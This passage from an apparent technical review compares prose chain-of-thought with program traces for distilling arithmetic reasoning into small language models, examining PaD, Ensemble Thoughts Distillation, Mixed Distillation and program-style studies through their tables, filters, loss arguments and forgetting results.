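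The filters probably differed too. The CoT set is almost as large as the whole GSM8K training set. If the teacher solves about 75% of the questions, filtering one pass of its traces by answer would leave around 5,600. The CoT set therefore probably includes traces with wrong answers, unless it comes from another source. The extra traces would help the CoT student but their lower quality would hurt it, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

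CodeT5's earlier training also gives PaD an advantage. CodeT5 has seen a great deal of source code, so it already knows much about how programs are written and mainly has to learn which program fits a word problem. It has had less practice writing explanations in English. The starting model can matter a lot even when the traces stay the same. Fu and colleagues trained two 760M models on one set of CoT traces, and T5 scored 16.2% on GSM8K validation questions while FlanT5 scored 21.8%. That 5.6-point difference is larger than the gap between PaD and CoT for two of the three CodeT5 students.

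The results therefore support programs as the better training data for arithmetic word problems when the student is a small model pretrained on code and an interpreter is available. They do not show that the same holds for students pretrained mainly on ordinary text.

### Tasks that code can and cannot compute

PaD's largest advantage came on Last Letter, where its students scored 100% and ordinary fine-tuning produced scores between 2.8% and 13.1%. The smallest CoT student of Ho and colleagues had scored 50.7% on the same split of the data. A short program shows why code does so well here:

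```python
names = "Ashish Tracey Varun Emil"
answer = "".join(name[-1] for name in names.split())
print(answer)
```

The program prints `hynl`. Only the names change between questions, so the student has to copy them correctly into a fixed template, and Python finds and joins the last letters. A CoT student has to recall the last letter of each name, which is awkward for a model whose tokens often contain several letters. A perfect score on this task shows that the student learned to hand the work to the interpreter reliably, but it is little evidence of whether the student would reason better when the template changes.

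Zhu and colleagues name commonsense tasks as a limit of their method, and the programs they trained on cover only arithmetic and symbolic questions.

### Lower loss on a more regular language

Zhu and colleagues' main explanation is that programs narrow the student's output space. Prose allows many wordings of the same step, and a student that writes code can use more of its capacity for reasoning and less for explaining it. As evidence, they report lower training and validation loss for programs than for CoT. They measured this with plain Transformer models instead of CodeT5, so CodeT5's pretraining on code can't be the cause. In a two-dimensional projection, the CoT model's outputs were also spread more evenly along one axis than the PaD model's. With half of the training data, the 220M student wrote grammatical Python about as often as gpt-3.5-turbo.

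Programs do narrow the output space, but code is also easier to predict than natural language, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, compared Java with English under three kinds of language model and found Java more predictable under all of them. Grammar explained only part of the difference, and they suggest that programmers also choose familiar, repetitive forms because code is hard to read and write. PaD's programs are even more regular. Nearly all begin with `def solution():` and end with `return result`, so a student that has learned this pattern has almost no loss on those tokens.

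The average loss includes the entropy of the teacher's traces as well as the student's divergence from the teacher. Changing from prose to code lowers the entropy, so the loss can fall even if the student is no closer to the teacher.

Suppose a prose student and a code student each give a probability of 0.6 to the correct operation in a problem. That choice adds 0.51 to the loss of each. If the prose trace also contains ten choices between two equally likely wordings, these add another 6.93 and bring the prose student's loss to 7.44, even though both students choose the right operation equally often.

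Later experiments confirm that loss is a poor way to compare different kinds of training text. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) trained students on full reasoning traces, shortened traces or answers alone. Qwen3.5 9B reached a lower final loss with answers alone (0.289) than with full traces from the larger Qwen teacher (0.314), but accuracy over a range of reasoning and knowledge tests was at most 78.1% with answers alone and at least 86.2% with full traces. With traces from another teacher, gpt-oss-120B, the larger students reached a lower loss on shortened traces than on full ones but were less accurate.

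Narrower output may still help a small student by giving it less to learn. The symbolic CoT results in the previous section are evidence against this as a general rule, because that format also replaced sentences with compact equations but lowered accuracy. A more direct test would count how often each student selects the right operations, ignoring arithmetic errors.

### Faulty programs with correct answers

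The second explanation for PaD's results is that its data are cleaner. Zhu and colleagues argue that CoT data contain wrong steps which no automatic check removes, whereas any wrong step in a program leads to a crash or a wrong answer. The apples program in the first section is a small counterexample, and one of the examples that Zhu and colleagues wrote for the teacher's prompt is another. In that question, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant. Each year it produces seven lemons that sell for $1.50 each, and it costs $3 to water and feed. After how many years will the owner start to earn money? Shortened, the program is:

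```python
years = 0
earnings = 0
while earnings < 90:
    years += 1
    earnings += 7 * 1.5 - 3
answer = years + 1
print(answer)
```

The tree earns $7.50 a year, so it earns back its $90 cost after 12 years and makes its first profit in year 13. The program prints 13, the correct answer. But its last step, which adds a year, works only because the earnings reach $90 exactly. If the tree cost $91, the loop would end in year 13 with the owner already in profit, and the program would print 14. This program passes both filters and would teach a student to add a year in cases where it shouldn't.

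Another hand-written example contains an error that checking execution alone would miss. Two trains each travel 80 miles one day and 150 the next, and the problem is to find how far each train went. The program doubles both distances and runs without error, but returns 460 instead of 230. An answer filter would catch this mistake, but the example was given to the teacher as a model solution.

A sounder version of the argument is that filtering traces by their answers should remove a larger share of faulty programs than of faulty prose. A program trace's answer comes from running its code, so an error in a line that affects the result usually carries through to the answer. A prose trace can contain a wrong calculation and still state the right answer. It is less clear how much this matters on GSM8K, because Zheng and colleagues found few wrong steps in correct prose solutions to its questions.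 Researchers can also filter CoT traces by their answers, as Ho and colleagues and Fu and colleagues did.

### What the student loses

As the students improved at arithmetic, they lost nearly all of their measured ability on other tasks. After PaD, the 770M student's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 28.1% to 1.9%, and the two smaller students' scores fell from 12.0% to 1.7% and from 10.2% to 2.0%. Training on answers alone lowered the 770M student's score to 1.1%, so the loss was not specific to programs. Training on prose had a similar effect in Fu and colleagues' experiments, where the 760M FlanT5 fell from 30.3% to 6.5% when prompted for direct answers and from 30.9% to 0.3% when prompted for CoT.

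Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to the student's size, arguing that a small model can master only a few abilities, so improving one weakens others. Fu and colleagues give a similar explanation. But the scores are too low for lost abilities to be the only cause. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have two possible answers and another five have at most five options. A student that guessed at random among the allowed answers would average at least 21.7%. A score of 1.9% suggests that most of the answers were not in a usable form, perhaps because the student wrote a `solution()` function for every question.

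The speed of the loss also suggests a change of output format. Fu and colleagues found that their students' CoT accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard had already dropped to zero at the first training checkpoints, while accuracy in mathematics was still rising gradually. They also found that training on questions without worked examples, as in PaD, gradually removed a student's ability to use such examples in its prompt, while including them in the training inputs preserved it.

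Larger and newer models can also carry a trained format over to unrelated inputs. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in meals and responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. The general scores of 19 models fine-tuned for mathematics, coding and nutrition were on average 33.2 points lower than those of the original models. Tang and colleagues recovered most of this loss by giving the fine-tuned model's response to the original model, which then wrote the final answer. This needs no retraining, but it requires running two models.

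*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), however, found little forgetting in most reasoning models developed from base models, including QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Base models have not had instruction training, so they have less instruction-following ability to lose than some of the models Tang and colleagues studied, such as those built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

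*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) tests the parameter explanation more directly, with a student close in size to PaD's. Reynolds trained a 250M FlanT5 to solve linear equations. Its accuracy on them rose from 3.1% to 12.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. When 6.2% of the training examples came from the sentence task, the student scored 83.8% on it and 11.7% on the equations, so 250M parameters can evidently support both abilities at these levels. Reynolds ran each condition once and, apart from the equations, measured only the task that was mixed in, so the result does not show that a small share of other data would preserve all the abilities BIG-Bench Hard tests. The loss may not matter for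 a student that will only receive school word problems, but a developer who expects other inputs has good reason to include examples of them in training.

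## Teaching one small model both formats

A student can learn both formats. Its training data includes each question twice, once with a prose solution and once with a program, and a different instruction precedes each copy. At test time, the instruction determines which kind of solution the student writes. Two studies from 2024 trained students this way and compared them with students trained on only prose or only programs.

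### Equations as a third format

*Distilling Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities into Small Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes Ensemble Thoughts Distillation (ETD). It uses the same teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo, and the same three sizes of CodeT5 as PaD, which came from a different group. ETD adds a third format, the equation trace, in which the model writes a system of linear equations and a separate solver solves it.

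Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen. An equation trace can state this directly as n + p = 11 and n = p + 5, and the solver returns n = 8 and p = 3. Python cannot run the line `n = p + 5` until `p` has a value, so a program has to compute `p` first, for example as `(11 - 5) / 2`. Zhu and colleagues observed that students trained on programs sometimes use variables with no value, which stops the interpreter. Linear equations, however, cannot express a loop or the product of two unknowns.

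The researchers wrote eight examples to guide the teacher and collected four traces per format for each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions. They filtered the traces in all three formats by answer.

| Format | Traces sampled | Traces kept | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 29,892 | 24,392 | 18.4% |
| Programs | 29,892 | 22,491 | 24.8% |
| Equations | 29,892 | 15,946 | 46.7% |

The teacher did far worse with equations than with prose or code. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining, which consisted mostly of natural language and programs. They applied the same filter to every format, so their comparison is cleaner than PaD's, where the CoT set probably included wrong answers. However, each student still had a different number of traces.

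### What each format gains from the others

The next table shows accuracy in percent for CodeT5-Base, the 220M-parameter student, trained on one trace per question in each format listed. Every dataset except GSM8K is an out-of-domain test.

| Training formats | Format of answer | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | CoT | 8.11 | 11.59 | 8.6 | 15.66 |
| Programs | Program | 22.44 | 37.16 | 31.4 | 46.5 |
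| Equations | Equations | 15.01 | 23.13 | 25.9 | 16.83 |
| CoT + programs | CoT | 7.96 | 13.12 | 11.3 | 14.16 |
| CoT + programs | Program | 25.01 | 39.59 | 35.6 | 53.16 |
| CoT + equations | CoT | 8.49 | 13.02 | 8.79 | 15.16 |
| CoT + equations | Equations | 17.13 | 26.62 | 28.19 | 20.5 |
| Programs + equations | Program | 26.23 | 39.59 | 34.8 | 59.0 |
| Programs + equations | Equations | 18.65 | 29.10 | 31.5 | 25.5 |
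| All three | CoT | 9.4 | 14.16 | 9.0 | 18.5 |
| All three | Program | 26.38 | 42.6 | 40.9 | 57.33 |
| All three | Equations | 20.84 | 31.87 | 34.0 | 29.16 |

Among the students trained on one format, the program student scored almost three times as high as the CoT student on GSM8K and led by 23 to 31 points on the other datasets. It also had slightly less training data. If the filter's pass rate is the same with one trace per question as with four, the CoT student had about 6,100 traces, the program student 5,600 and the equation student 4,000.

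This gap is harder to attribute to the interpreter alone than PaD's was. By the same rough estimate that could explain all of PaD's gap, a calculator would raise this CoT student only to about 14%, eight points below the program student, though Zhu and colleagues did not test one. The equation student's results also suggest other causes, since a solver did its arithmetic and it still scored seven points lower than the program student on GSM8K and 30 points lower on MultiArith. Some of that difference probably comes from having fewer equation traces and from CodeT5's pretraining on code.

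Comparing scores across papers is a poor way to judge such gaps. PaD's 220M student trained on programs scored almost seven points lower than this one, although both used the same teacher, starting model and questions. The number of examples in the teacher's prompt and the training settings may explain the difference.

Training on mixed formats improved the model's program results much more than its CoT results. Adding CoT traces to the program data raised the program score on GSM8K from 22.44% to 25.01%, or 34 more correct answers out of 1,319. Adding programs to the CoT data lowered the CoT score from 8.11% to 7.96%, or two fewer correct answers. Even with all three formats in the training data, the CoT score reached only 9.4%.

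A likely reason is that the interpreter does the arithmetic when the student writes a program, but the student must do it itself when it answers in prose. If the second format teaches the student to plan better, its programs improve directly, while its prose answers can still fail on the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The gains may also come from having more data of any kind. A student trained on two formats sees about twice as many traces as a student trained on one. It also gets about twice as much training, because Zhu and colleagues made ten passes through the data in each case. The equation results allow a rough check. One trace per question in all three formats comes to about 15,700 traces, almost the same as the 15,946 in the full equation set with four traces per question. The student trained on the three formats solved 20.84% of GSM8K with equations,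 while the student trained on equations alone solved 27.21%. For solving problems with equations, more equation traces therefore helped more than a mixture of about the same size. The mixture is useful when the teacher cannot supply enough good traces in the preferred format, or when the student will use several formats at test time.

### Falling back from programs to prose

The complete ETD student trained on all 62,829 traces. At test time it first writes a program. If Python cannot run the program, the student writes equations. If the solver cannot solve the equations, the student writes a prose solution. Zhu and colleagues chose this order because programs were the most accurate format and prose the least accurate when each was used alone.

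Falling back cannot lower the score, since a program that crashes gives no answer anyway. But it cannot help with a program that runs and returns a wrong number, because the student stops there. The gain is accordingly modest. The 220M student solved 38.89% of GSM8K with programs alone and 40.63% with the fallback, a difference of about 23 questions. Quadrupling the traces in each format had a much larger effect, raising the program score from 26.38% to 38.89%. (In one passage the paper gives 38.89% for one trace per question as well, which contradicts its own results table.)

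The three sizes of ETD student scored 33.58%, 40.63% and 42.45% on GSM8K, compared with 18.87%, 27.21% and 33.13% for students trained on equations alone. The paper presents the difference, which averages about 20 points over the four datasets, as the benefit of diverse reasoning. Much of it must come from answering with programs, which were already the better format for students trained on a single format. The paper also describes ETD as the best method for students of this size, but it lists PaD's 770M student at 39.2%. PaD's published version reports 44.9% for that student, using programs only. At 60M and 220M, ETD leads PaD by about one point.

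A year earlier, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) had used the same kind of fallback with larger students in *MAmmoTH*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 260,000 mathematics solutions from 13 datasets. About 70,000 of the solutions were programs, many of them written by GPT-4 and filtered by answer. The 7B Llama 2 student averaged 32% on nine test sets when trained on the prose solutions, 41% when trained on the programs and 47.9% when trained on both. The prose and program subsets cover different questions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of format. Yue and colleagues found that prose mainly helped with abstract multiple-choice questions, which no convenient Python function can solve. Trying a program first and falling back on prose improved the score on every test set.

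### Mixed Distillation and its weighted loss

*Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Models Reason Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2024) combines prose and programs differently. This is not the group that compared long and short traces. The method weights the two formats separately for each training question, and at test time the student generates solutions in both formats and chooses its answer by vote.

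The teacher was again gpt-3.5-turbo. Li and colleagues sampled 20 prose solutions and 20 programs for each question, which for GSM8K comes to almost 300,000 traces before filtering. They removed programs that did not run and prose that gave no answer. They then took a majority vote within each format, compared both results with the known answer and sorted the questions into four types:

| Type | Majority answer correct in | Approximate share | Treatment |
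|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programs only | 10% | Repeated more often in training |
| 2 | Prose only | 10% | Repeated more often in training |
| 3 | Both formats | 60% | Weighted by how often each format succeeded |
| 4 | Neither format | 20% | Removed |

The paper describes Type 1 as problems with large or intensive calculations, but its two examples do not fit that description well. In one, a shop raises the price of a $201 T-shirt by $217 and sells 14 shirts. The prose solution correctly calculates 201 + 217 × 14 = 3,239, but it should have added the two prices before multiplying, which gives 5,852. In the other, the prose solution correctly calculates the saving on one pack of milk but then treats it as the saving on two. In both cases the program's advantage came from a better plan, not from the interpreter. Two chosen examples do not show how common such cases are.

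In one Type 2 example, angle A of a triangle is 60 degrees and angle B is twice angle C. The prose solution sets up an equation and finds that B is 80 degrees. The program needs a value for C before it can calculate B, so it sets C to 1 and returns 2. An equation trace like those used in ETD would avoid this problem because the two conditions form a linear system.

For Type 3 questions, the loss is

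L₃ = (1 − λ) L_CoT + λ L_PoT, with λ = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where L_CoT and L_PoT are the ordinary trace losses for prose and programs, n₁ is the number of prose samples with the correct answer and n₂ is the number of correct programs. If 5 of the 20 prose solutions and 15 of the 20 programs are correct, λ is 15/20, or 0.75, and the loss is 0.25 L_CoT + 0.75 L_PoT. Lowering the program loss by one then counts as much as lowering the prose loss by three. If both formats succeed equally often, λ is 0.5. The aim is for the student to become more consistent in the format that suits a question, so that this format's answer tends to win the vote.

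For Types 1 and 2, the loss is L_CoT + L_PoT. This is a strange choice because it gives both formats full weight, even though most of one format's votes on these questions went to a wrong answer. The paper does not specify whether the student trains on those wrong solutions or only on the few correct ones.

There is also reason to doubt that the sorting and weighting contributed to the reported scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Model Better Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), fixes λ at 0.5 and has no problem types. Both versions report results for three of the same mixed students on four datasets with three ways of answering, and all 36 scores match between the versions. Two different training procedures would almost never produce identical scores, so it is unclear which procedure produced these. They are better read as evidence about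 mixing formats in general than about this particular loss.

### Programs against prose in three students

Li and colleagues trained a separate student for each dataset. One base model, T5-Large, has 770 million parameters and was pretrained mainly on ordinary text. The other two are LLaMA2-7B, a general model, and CodeLlama-7B, a version of it with additional training on code. For both 7B models, they kept the original weights fixed and trained about 160 million added ones. This training fits on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

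Each score below comes from a majority vote over 20 solutions. In the two columns that combine formats, ten solutions are prose and ten are programs. "Two students" means a CoT student and a program student voting together, and "mixed" means one student trained on both formats.

| Dataset and student | CoT student | Program student | Two students, both formats | Mixed, CoT | Mixed, programs | Mixed, both formats |
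|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: T5-Large | 10.5 | 22.5 | 24.8 | 10.6 | 23.6 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K: LLaMA2-7B | 40.1 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 41.5 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K: CodeLlama-7B | 34.2 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| SVAMP: T5-Large | 32.5 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 34.5 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| SVAMP: LLaMA2-7B | 69.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| SVAMP: CodeLlama-7B | 71.0 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
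| ASDiv: T5-Large | 18.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 19.0 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| ASDiv: LLaMA2-7B | 62.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| ASDiv: CodeLlama-7B | 60.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| StrategyQA: T5-Large | 54.3 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 59.1 |
| StrategyQA: LLaMA2-7B | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 69.4 |
| StrategyQA: CodeLlama-7B | 66.4 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

The T5-Large results show that a student model can benefit from program traces without having specialized in code. Its GSM8K score was more than twice as high with programs as with prose, and its ASDiv score was three times as high. PaD and ETD left this question open because they tested only CodeT5.

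Earlier training on code still matters a great deal. LLaMA2-7B and CodeLlama-7B have the same size and architecture, so the difference between them comes mainly from the extra code training. On GSM8K, CodeLlama scored 5.9 points lower than LLaMA2 with prose and 5.4 points higher with programs. With the same teacher and questions, the advantage of programs over prose was 6.4 points for LLaMA2 and 17.7 points for CodeLlama. An experiment that used only a code model would make programs look much better than one that used only a general model.

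For arithmetic, the advantage was smaller in the general 7B model than in T5-Large, possibly because a larger model makes fewer mistakes when it calculates in prose, and voting removes some of those that remain. Such mistakes still occur. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a CoT student based on LLaMA2-7B multiplied 244 by 146 and got 35,920 instead of 35,624.

### Where the advantage of programs disappears

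On StrategyQA, the two formats were almost equal. The test has 229 questions, so LLaMA2-7B's scores of 67.7% and 68.0% differ by one question at most, and T5-Large's three-point gap is about seven questions. The explanation lies in what the "programs" contain. For the earlier question about frost at college commencements, such a program might look like this:

```python
def solution():
    """Some colleges hold commencements in December.
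    Frost is common in December in cold places.
    So the answer is yes."""
    result = True
    return result
```

All the reasoning is in ordinary prose between the triple quotation marks, as a comment that Python ignores, so the comparison is between prose alone and prose wrapped in code. Li and colleagues suggest that the code may still help somewhat by forcing a definite answer, since a model writing prose can end by saying that the answer is unknown.

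The number of votes also matters. For LLaMA2-7B, on what appears to be SVAMP, the CoT student scored 61% with two samples and the program student only 47.5%. With eight samples the scores were 70.5% and 71%, and programs had a clear lead only with 14, at 75.5% against 69%. Someone limited to one or two attempts per question might reasonably prefer the CoT student here, even though programs lead by 7.5 points with 20 votes.

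The amount of training data had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on subsets of the SVAMP training set, programs worked better than prose only when the subset included more than about three quarters of the 800 questions. They conclude that a student needs a minimum amount of data to learn to write programs. They ran this test only with LLaMA2-7B, so T5-Large may need more or less data.

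The most direct evidence against programs comes from an out-of-domain test of LLaMA2-7B, which differs between the two versions of the paper. In the published version, the model was trained on GSM8K and tested on SVAMP and ASDiv. In the earlier version, it was trained on SVAMP and tested on GSM8K and ASDiv.

| Training data | Test data | CoT student | Program student | Two students, both formats | Mixed, CoT | Mixed, programs | Mixed, both formats |
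|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 64.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K | ASDiv | 63.2 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| SVAMP | GSM8K | 19.0 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 20.3 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| SVAMP | ASDiv | 50.9 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 52.8 | 61.6 | 62.6 |

Prose supervision scored eight points higher than program supervision in the first row, but program supervision scored one point higher in the second and at least ten points higher in the others. On SVAMP, the CoT student trained on GSM8K scored only 5 points lower than students trained on SVAMP itself, while the program student trained on GSM8K scored 20.5 points lower.

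This might be because SVAMP questions often include numbers that the solution does not need. In one of the paper's examples, a baker makes 19 cakes and 131 pastries and sells 70 cakes and 88 pastries, and the question is how many more pastries than cakes the baker made. A LLaMA2-7B program student stored all four numbers in variables and subtracted the pastries sold from the pastries made, which gave 43 instead of 112. A student trained on GSM8K, where most numbers in a question belong in the solution, may have learned to use every variable it defines, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

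The reversal is weak evidence. The paper lists 300 SVAMP test questions, but its scores in both tables move in steps of half a point, which is consistent with 200. With 200 questions, the eight-point gap would be 16 questions, or about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores were independent. Programs did better in ETD, where CodeT5-Base, also trained on GSM8K, solved 31.4% of SVAMP with programs and 8.6% with prose. The reversal suggests that a general 7B student can lose the advantage of programs when the questions change, but it doesn't show that prose transfers better as a rule.

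### Diversity, extra data and voting

Unlike a program student, a mixed student that votes across formats has also trained on prose and takes half of its votes from prose. Comparing it with a pair of single-format students separates the effects of these two differences, because the pair also votes across formats but neither student has trained on both.

Across the 12 combinations of dataset and student in the main table, replacing the program student with the pair adds 1.5 points on average. Replacing the pair with one mixed student adds another 2.3 points and improves the score in 11 of the 12 cases. Training on both formats therefore accounts for somewhat more of the gain than voting across them. Deploying the mixed student also takes fewer resources, since it is one model instead of two.

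The benefit is uneven, though. On GSM8K, the mixed student scored 0.2 points below the pair for T5-Large, 1.2 points above it for CodeLlama, and 4.1 points above it for LLaMA2-7B. In the out-of-domain test on SVAMP, the pair scored three points lower than the CoT student alone, because the program student's poor answers made the vote less accurate. The mixed student scored 13 points higher than the pair, mostly because its programs were better. Adding prose to its training had raised its program score from 56.5% to 70.0%, but made no difference to its programs on ASDiv.

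On the three mathematics datasets, mixed training raised program scores by 2.6 points on average and CoT scores by 1.1, an imbalance also found in ETD. The two studies used different students, filters and training methods, so the pattern is probably general for small students and arithmetic problems. On StrategyQA, where the programs compute nothing, mixed training lowered the program scores slightly.

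Li and colleagues did not train a program student on 40 programs per question, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the extra traces. This is a less serious concern than in ETD because their single-format students already had up to 20 traces per question, and 20 more of the same kind would probably add little. They also capped training at 8,000 steps, so if all the runs reached that cap, the mixed student did not train longer than the others. Format diversity seems to give a real gain of a few points at most on familiar questions, much smaller than the gap between programs and prose in T5-Large.

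Voting across both formats can bring a similar benefit without fine-tuning. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, tested five large models on five mathematics and table-reading benchmarks. With 40 samples per question, prose alone averaged 84.6%, programs alone 82.9% and an equal mixture 85.6%. Mixed votes help because the formats tend to produce different errors. A prose solution may subtract incorrectly, while a program may use division where it needs a remainder, and these mistakes seldom lead to the same number. When both formats produce the same wrong answer, the usual cause is a shared misreading of the question, such as treating the break-even year as the first profitable one.

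Saparkhan and colleagues also tried the idea on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which at first solved 35.6% of MATH problems with prose and 19.2% with programs. They had the model translate existing prose solutions into programs and kept 2,790 that returned the correct answer. They then trained two adapters, small sets of added weights that can be switched on and off, one for each format. This raised single-attempt program accuracy to 32.4%. Voting over prose alone reached 51.4%, and voting over both formats reached 52.8%. The model wrote the programs itself, without a larger teacher, so a student that lacks program traces can produce some of its own if it has prose solutions.

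These researchers propose to stop sampling as soon as one prose solution and one program agree. With the large models, this rule settled 78.6% of questions after two samples. With the small model, stopping as soon as any prose solution agreed with any program lowered accuracy to 49.8%, below ordinary voting over prose solutions. Agreement between formats seems to be a less reliable sign of a correct answer when the model is weak.

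Experiments with general instruction data provide less direct support for mixing. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares 14 base models before training and after training on code, natural language or equal parts of both. Code or the mixture gave the best result on 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks and 64% of natural-language tasks. One of these two conditions would be best half the time by chance, so the first figure is much more informative than the second.

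### Keeping the ability to reason in prose

For a student that already reasons well, the main reason to mix formats may be to avoid losing an existing skill. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking on interleaved traces, which alternate text, code and the interpreter's output. The teacher was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Without tools, the student solved 54.3% of BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, before training and 34.1% after training on interleaved traces alone.

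The student had learned to depend on the interpreter. Without it, the student wrote programs in its text, made up their output and continued from the invented results, and 44% of its solutions reached the length limit before they finished. When Cheng and colleagues mixed text-only traces into the training data, accuracy without tools recovered to 49.0% and the share of unfinished solutions fell to 19%. Accuracy with tools hardly changed on BeyondAIME, at 53.0% compared with 53.5%, and rose from 75.0% to 78.3% on another competition benchmark.

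*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar effect on easier questions. Training only on examples that used tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of factual questions. A mixture of examples with and without tools did better than tool examples alone on every dataset tested. The CodeT5 students in ETD showed no comparable loss, but they had little accuracy to lose because they solved under 10% of GSM8K in prose to begin with.

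## Which features of a program trace help

Besides operations for an interpreter, a program trace contains variable names, the syntax of a particular language and sometimes comments, any of which could help or hinder a student. PaD, ETD and Mixed Distillation each compared prose with one style of program, while Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) compared prose with six styles in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*. Their teacher was gpt-3.5-turbo, and their students were the 6.7B and 30B versions of Galactica, which Meta had pretrained on scientific text and code.

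### One problem in four styles

Suppose a library has 48 novels and 35 atlases, and it lends out 12 novels and 9 atlases. How many atlases are left? A CoT trace might read:

> The library had 35 atlases and lent out 9 of them. 35 − 9 = 26. The answer is 26.

A self-describing program takes its variable names from the question, as PaD's programs do:

```python
novels = 48
atlases = 35
novels_lent = 12
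atlases_lent = 9
atlases_left = atlases - atlases_lent
print(atlases_left)
```

A comment-describing program numbers its variables and explains them in comments:

```python
v1 = 48        # novels
v2 = 35        # atlases
v3 = 12        # novels lent out
v4 = 9         # atlases lent out
v5 = v2 - v4   # atlases left
print(v5)
```

A non-describing program is the same code with the comments deleted:

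```python
v1 = 48
v2 = 35
v3 = 12
v4 = 9
v5 = v2 - v4
print(v5)
```

All three programs print 26. Names and comments make no difference to the interpreter, so they can only affect how well the student writes the program.

Jie and colleagues collected each style in Python and in the Wolfram Language, used by the mathematics software Mathematica. Programs in the two languages look much alike on a problem this simple but differ more on equations. To express that B is twice as old as C, a Wolfram program can store `b == 2*c` and pass it to a built-in solver, while a Python program needs the SymPy library and has to declare each unknown first.

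### Building the training sets

The researchers first wrote traces for 20 questions by hand. For each remaining question, they used an embedding model to find the five most similar questions that already had a trace, and included those as examples in the teacher's prompt. They then ran the program the teacher wrote and added it to the pool of examples if its result matched the known answer. They repeated this three to five times, so later rounds had more examples to choose from. For questions where the teacher's programs still failed, they wrote the programs by hand.

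This last step makes the comparison fairer than the one in ETD, because every format should cover the same questions, including the hard ones.

The check on CoT traces was weaker because no interpreter can run them. The researchers extracted the answer from each trace's final sentence and ignored the steps. This matters little for GSM8K but could matter more for MathQA, where each word problem has five answer choices and a lucky guess is more likely.

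### Names, comments and languages

The table shows accuracy in percent with one solution per question. Jie and colleagues trained on all three datasets, using a random 15,000 questions from MathQA.

| Format | GSM8K, 6.7B | MathQA, 6.7B | SVAMP, 6.7B | GSM8K, 30B | MathQA, 30B | SVAMP, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41.0 | 58.7 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Python, descriptive names | 57.1 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
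| Python, abstract names and comments | 56.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 68.7 | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Python, abstract names only | 56.3 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| Wolfram, descriptive names | 50.2 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 73.9 |
| Wolfram, abstract names and comments | 57.0 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 75.9 |
| Wolfram, abstract names only | 53.4 | 63.0 | 58.6 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 73.1 |

On GSM8K, the smaller student scored 15.3 points higher with the barest Python than with prose, and descriptive names added only another 0.8. On SVAMP, descriptive names raised the smaller student's score by 10.2 points and the larger one's by 6.5. Names probably help more on SVAMP because many of its questions contain unneeded numbers. In the library problem, the names `atlases` and `atlases_lent` show which two quantities belong together, while a student using `v1` to `v4` has to get that information from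 the question. Jie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The advantage of programs over prose was smaller for the larger student. With descriptive Python, it fell from 16.1 to 10.9 points on GSM8K, from 15.5 to 10.3 on SVAMP and from 6.1 to 0.6 on MathQA. On MathQA, the larger student scored higher with prose than with any Wolfram format or with abstract Python. Jie and colleagues conclude that programs consistently and significantly outperform prose, but that is too strong for the larger student's MathQA results.

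Python scored higher than Wolfram in 16 of 18 comparisons between programs of the same style. Both languages do the arithmetic correctly, so the students must have written worse programs in Wolfram, probably because Galactica was pretrained on less of it. The best style also depends on the language. For the smaller student on GSM8K, descriptive names scored 6.8 points lower than comments in Wolfram but slightly higher in Python.

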